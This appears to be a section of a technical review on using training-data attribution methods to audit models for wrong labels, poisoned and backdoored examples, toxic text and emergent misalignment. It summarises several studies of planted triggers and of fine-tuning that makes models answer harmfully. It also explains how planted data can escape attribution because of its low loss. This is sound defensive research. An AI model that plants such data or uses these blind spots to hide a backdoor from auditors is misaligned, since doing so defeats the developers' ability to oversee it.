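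### Wrong labels

An auditor checking for wrong labels usually has no query to trace, so each training example serves as its own query. In the simplest version, the score is the squared length of the example's gradient. Suppose a two-class model is 95% sure that an image shows a cat. The residual has size 0.05 if the label is "cat" and 0.95 if it is "dog", so the score is 361 times higher for "dog".

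Yeh and colleagues found flipped labels by checking the examples with the largest residuals first. Their logistic regression probably couldn't memorise the wrong labels, but a large network can. Once the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9999, the example looks like any other well-learned one. It is therefore better for an auditor to compute the scores at an early checkpoint or with a smaller model.

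Gradients may be little more useful than the loss for finding poisoned and harmful examples. With cross-entropy, the size of the correct output's residual is $1-p = 1-e^{-L}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct output and $L$ is the loss. Ranking examples by residual therefore gives the same order as ranking them by loss, and computing the loss needs no backpropagation. Either ranking will also include ambiguous examples with correct labels, so someone has to check the examples by hand.

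### The low-loss penalty

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) studied attacks that add a few training examples to make a model misclassify particular inputs, called targets. In its first test, which should have been easy, image networks learned to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes, so the 150 examples were clearly responsible.

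Even so, none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero. Influence functions ranked frogs highest. The zeros' median loss was often several orders of magnitude smaller than the photographs', and their gradients were correspondingly small.

Hammoudeh and Lowd call this the low-loss penalty. They prove that for any model with a single output, a lower loss always means a smaller slope at the output if the loss is strictly convex and either always decreases or is symmetric around zero. The full gradient also depends on how sensitive the network is to the example, which the proof doesn't cover, but the measured gradient lengths closely followed the losses.

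Estimators that used only the final model did up to ten times worse than TracIn, whose checkpoints included some from when the zeros still had a higher loss. TracIn also did better when it scored every example at every checkpoint than when it credited only the examples in recent batches. The zeros' median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within a single pass through the data, so crediting only recent batches made each zero's score depend heavily on when its batch came up.

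### Renormalized influence

Their remedy is unit normalization, which they call renormalization. Applied to TracIn, it gives a score called gradient aggregated similarity (GAS):

$$\text{GAS}(z,z_q)=\sum_c \eta_c\,\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta_c),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_q;\theta_c)\big)$$

The query's label is the final model's prediction, even if that prediction is wrong, because the auditor wants to know what caused it. A layerwise version normalizes each layer's gradient separately. In one network, the first and last layers had 0.04% of the parameters but supplied more than half of the gradient's length, so without this step they could hide a signal in the other layers.

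Renormalization improved the detection of the handwritten zeros by a factor of up to 25. Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on four published attacks. Starting from one known target, they removed the highest-scoring training examples and retrained, repeating this until the model no longer made the attacker's prediction:

| Attack | Planted examples removed | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|
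| Speech recognition, with a trigger sound | 98.4% | 0.07% |
| Images, with a trigger pattern | 87.6% | 0.50% |
| Sentiment of text, one target phrase | 99.6% | 0.02% |
| Images, one target image | 65.1% | 0.02% |

The procedure stops only when the attack fails on the known target, so the effect on other inputs is better evidence that the removal works. After the removal, the trigger sound worked on 4.7% of all targets, down from 100%, and the trigger pattern on 11.9%, down from 90.5%.

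Normalization also helped with ordinary data. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose test images that a network sometimes misclassified, removed the training images with the highest scores for each, and retrained. At every removal fraction, removing images by renormalized score raised the misclassification rate at least as much as removing them by original score. Unlike the attack tests, which measure only whether a method finds planted examples, this test measures actual influence.

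When an auditor doesn't know which inputs an attacker has targeted, GAS scores can help find them. For most inputs, the training examples' scores roughly follow a bell curve, but for a target, a cluster of examples scores far higher than the rest. Ranking inputs by the size of this upper tail identified the targets almost perfectly for three of the attacks. For the attack on single images, the target ranked first about three times in four. The method relies on planted examples being rare and unusually influential, so it is less suitable when they make up a large share of the data.

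### Low loss as a warning sign

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) uses low loss early in training to identify examples planted to create a backdoor, which is a learned link between a trigger and a particular label. The researchers trained an image classifier on data in which 10% of the examples were planted, using nine different attacks. Loss always fell faster on planted examples than on clean ones, and for six of the attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell fastest for the most effective attacks, probably because a simple trigger is much easier to learn than the varied appearance of a real object.

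Simply flagging the examples with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some planted examples keep a high loss, and after about 20 passes many clean examples have a low one. Li and colleagues therefore changed the training objective to widen the gap. When an example's loss drops below 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.61, training pushes it back up. Clean examples stay near that level, while planted ones still fall well below it. The table shows what share of the 1% of examples with the lowest loss were planted, for one attack:

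| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with the 0.5 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 89% | 100% |
| Part of ImageNet | 21% | 100% |

Choosing at random would give 10%, so low loss after ordinary training was a weak signal on two of the three datasets. The method was also less effective against triggers that resemble natural image features. It isolates the same share of every dataset, even one nobody has tampered with, so isolating an example is not evidence of an attack.

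GAS and anti-backdoor learning complement each other. The latter uses the loss history to find examples the model learned suspiciously fast, which doesn't require a known target. GAS can then check whether an example's gradient matches that of a suspicious prediction. The loss history is probably less useful for language models, because common words and repeated templates also reach a low loss early. Comparing a passage with others of the same type would be more informative than applying one threshold to the whole corpus.

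### Toxic text

Standard influence functions can also fail for reasons other than low loss. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a billion tokens of web text and looked for the documents that made it produce toxic language, using the average gradient of many toxic completions as the query. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents and retraining lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents lowered it by 33%, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 21%.

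Coalson and colleagues blame two features of the scores. Punctuation and common words contributed to the scores although they had nothing to do with toxicity, and a single score for a long document could hide a short toxic passage. IF-Guide makes three main changes:

1. It subtracts the average gradient of non-toxic completions from the query, which reduces the effect of features that all text shares.
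2. It scores each training token separately and considers only the top 1%, giving priority to documents with many high-scoring tokens.
3. Instead of deleting the selected tokens and their immediate neighbours, it trains the model to give them a lower probability. These make up at most 2% of all tokens.

The table shows how often at least one of 25 completions of a prompt was toxic:

| Model | Ordinary training | Training without documents a classifier flagged as toxic | IF-Guide |
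|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0% | 30.4% | 5.4% |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1% | 35.7% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3% | 35.0% | 8.5% |

These are large reductions, but the comparison doesn't show how much came from better data selection, because IF-Guide also penalises the selected data instead of removing it. The same classifier selected the toxic queries and judged the results. With a different classifier, designed to detect subtler toxicity, the rate for Pythia-1B fell from 56.3% to 23.0%. IF-Guide also made the models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

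Scoring tokens individually prevents surprising tokens from outweighing confidently predicted ones in a document's total, but each token's score still contains its own factor $1-p$, which is close to zero when the model predicts that token confidently. If the model has memorised a toxic phrase, the phrase's tokens could all fall outside the top 1% of scores. Coalson and colleagues did not sort their results by loss, so it is unclear how often this happened.

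### Misaligned behaviour

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one kind of bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. These answers may share almost no words with the data that caused them, so a text search is little help for finding it.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to test questions were then misaligned. They scored the training examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and retrained, using 12 runs for each condition. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random fifth had almost no effect. An example's loss barely predicted its effect on misalignment.

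Training on even the lowest-scoring 5% of examples made about 20% of answers misaligned, compared with up to 60% for the highest-scoring 5%. Paulo and colleagues suggest that some examples matter less when stronger ones are present, so an example that scores low in one dataset may not score low in another.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replaced the query's loss gradient with the gradient of an internal signal associated with a trait such as "evil". This removes the query's residual, much as using the margin does, but the training example's residual remains. They also tested a method that compares the model's internal state on each training answer with its state on the answer it would write itself. This method uses no loss gradient, but its score is still near zero if the model already writes almost the same answer. Filtering the training data with these methods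 and retraining changed how often misaligned traits appeared. The simplest method, which only measures the trait's signal on the training text, was about 20 times faster than influence functions.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a sample of one million pretraining documents. The documents linked to the features behind misalignment included recurring stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin of those features, but confirming this would require training a model without them.

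### A planted behaviour in a language model

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution when the cause was known. Early in a reinforcement learning run, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received extra reward for some answers that linked two nonsense words. In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining reduced this behaviour in all three runs, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

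Among the steps that had produced a gradient, no method was noticeably better than chance at finding the answers responsible for the behaviour. Across all steps, 38–42% of the answers that the attribution methods ranked highest were responsible ones, compared with about 9% by chance, but ranking by gradient length alone, with no reference to the behaviour, gave 39–42%. In GRPO, a group of answers with equal rewards produces no gradient, and the extra reward made the rewards unequal. Gradient length therefore identified the steps in which the model was learning something, but not which answers taught it the behaviour.

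Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each answer in a new set, using a checkpoint at which 82–93% of the answers showed the behaviour. The model rarely wrote answers without the behaviour by then, so the average log-probability of an answer's tokens predicted whether it showed the behaviour at least as well as any gradient method did. After a correction for this, GAS did no better than chance in one run and somewhat better in two, and a second sample of answers reversed one of the positive results.

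The gradients of the nonsense word's own tokens gave a more consistent signal. Their average cosine was 0.11 to 0.30 with a query built from real answers containing the word, but close to zero or negative with a query that put the word at the start of an artificial reply. This supports scoring individual tokens, as IF-Guide does, and building queries from the model's actual outputs. The test covered only one small model and one planted word, so the result may not extend to behaviour spread across a whole answer.

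### Whether rankings survive

One reply to many of these criticisms is that an auditor only needs to rank the training examples in the right order. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for a simplified method that leaves out the curvature correction. The method is meant for choosing which examples to remove, so it doesn't need to predict how much the loss would change.

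Their results support the reply to some extent. In a misaligned Mistral model, a random example of insecure code had an 86.5% chance of scoring higher than a random example of secure code when both were compared with the model's harmful answers. In a Qwen model the chance was only 60.4%. Reddy and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring 20% of a large instruction dataset, and models trained on the rest were harder to jailbreak. Paulo and colleagues split their data into tenths ranked by score and trained on each tenth separately. The higher-scoring tenths generally produced more misalignment.

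These figures can overstate how well a method would work in a real audit, where harmful examples are usually rare. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless examples follow bell curves with equal spread, and a harmful example outranks a harmless one 86.5% of the time. A cutoff that flags 1% of the harmless examples would then catch about 22% of the harmful ones. If one example in 1,000 is harmful, about 98% of the flagged examples would be harmless.

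The reply also holds only if the errors shrink every score by a similar factor, which they don't when loss is low. Without normalization, a clean outlier can outrank a planted example whose gradient matches the query far better. The handwritten zeros are a real case in which the ranking was wrong.

Raw scores are therefore most useful for ranking examples that the model predicts about equally well. An auditor could group the training data by loss and rank the examples within each group, or compare the raw ranking with a normalized one. An example that ranks high only after normalization is worth investigating, but it could be a common template whose gradient happens to match.

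### What an auditor can conclude from a near-zero score

If the gradient is accurate, a near-zero score means that a small further training step on the example would barely change the query's loss. Clearing the example of responsibility requires further evidence, and the most useful check depends on which other explanation the auditor suspects:

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
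|---|---|---|
| The model learned the example during this training run | Loss history, then scores from an earlier checkpoint | The loss started high and fell, and the earlier score is large |
| The model could already predict the example | Loss before this training run began | The loss was low from the start |
| Similar examples share the effect | Remove the whole group and retrain | The behaviour changes much more than when one is removed |
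| The example had little effect | Remove it with all similar examples and retrain | The behaviour stays the same |

Checking the loss history takes the least computation of these checks if the developer recorded it, and it shows which checkpoints to examine. It can't show what the example taught the model, because a fast fall in loss is normal for easy text. A large score at an earlier checkpoint links the example to the query, but the link may come from a shared format. Only retraining without the example measures its effect directly. The retraining has to start from a model that has not yet learned the behaviour, because otherwise the behaviour could persist without the data.

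The auditor also needs to retrain with the same number of random examples removed, as a control, and to run each version several times. In Nautiyal's experiment, three runs with identical settings showed the planted behaviour on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts, so a difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

A search for matching text can supplement these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes tools that find exact or nearly exact copies of a model's output in trillions of training tokens. These tools can find a copied passage even when its gradient is small, but they miss data that caused the behaviour without sharing the output's wording. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of attribution can give an incomplete picture, and that someone could pick whichever method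 supports the claim they want to make. Choosing the methods and cutoffs before looking at the scores would reduce that risk.
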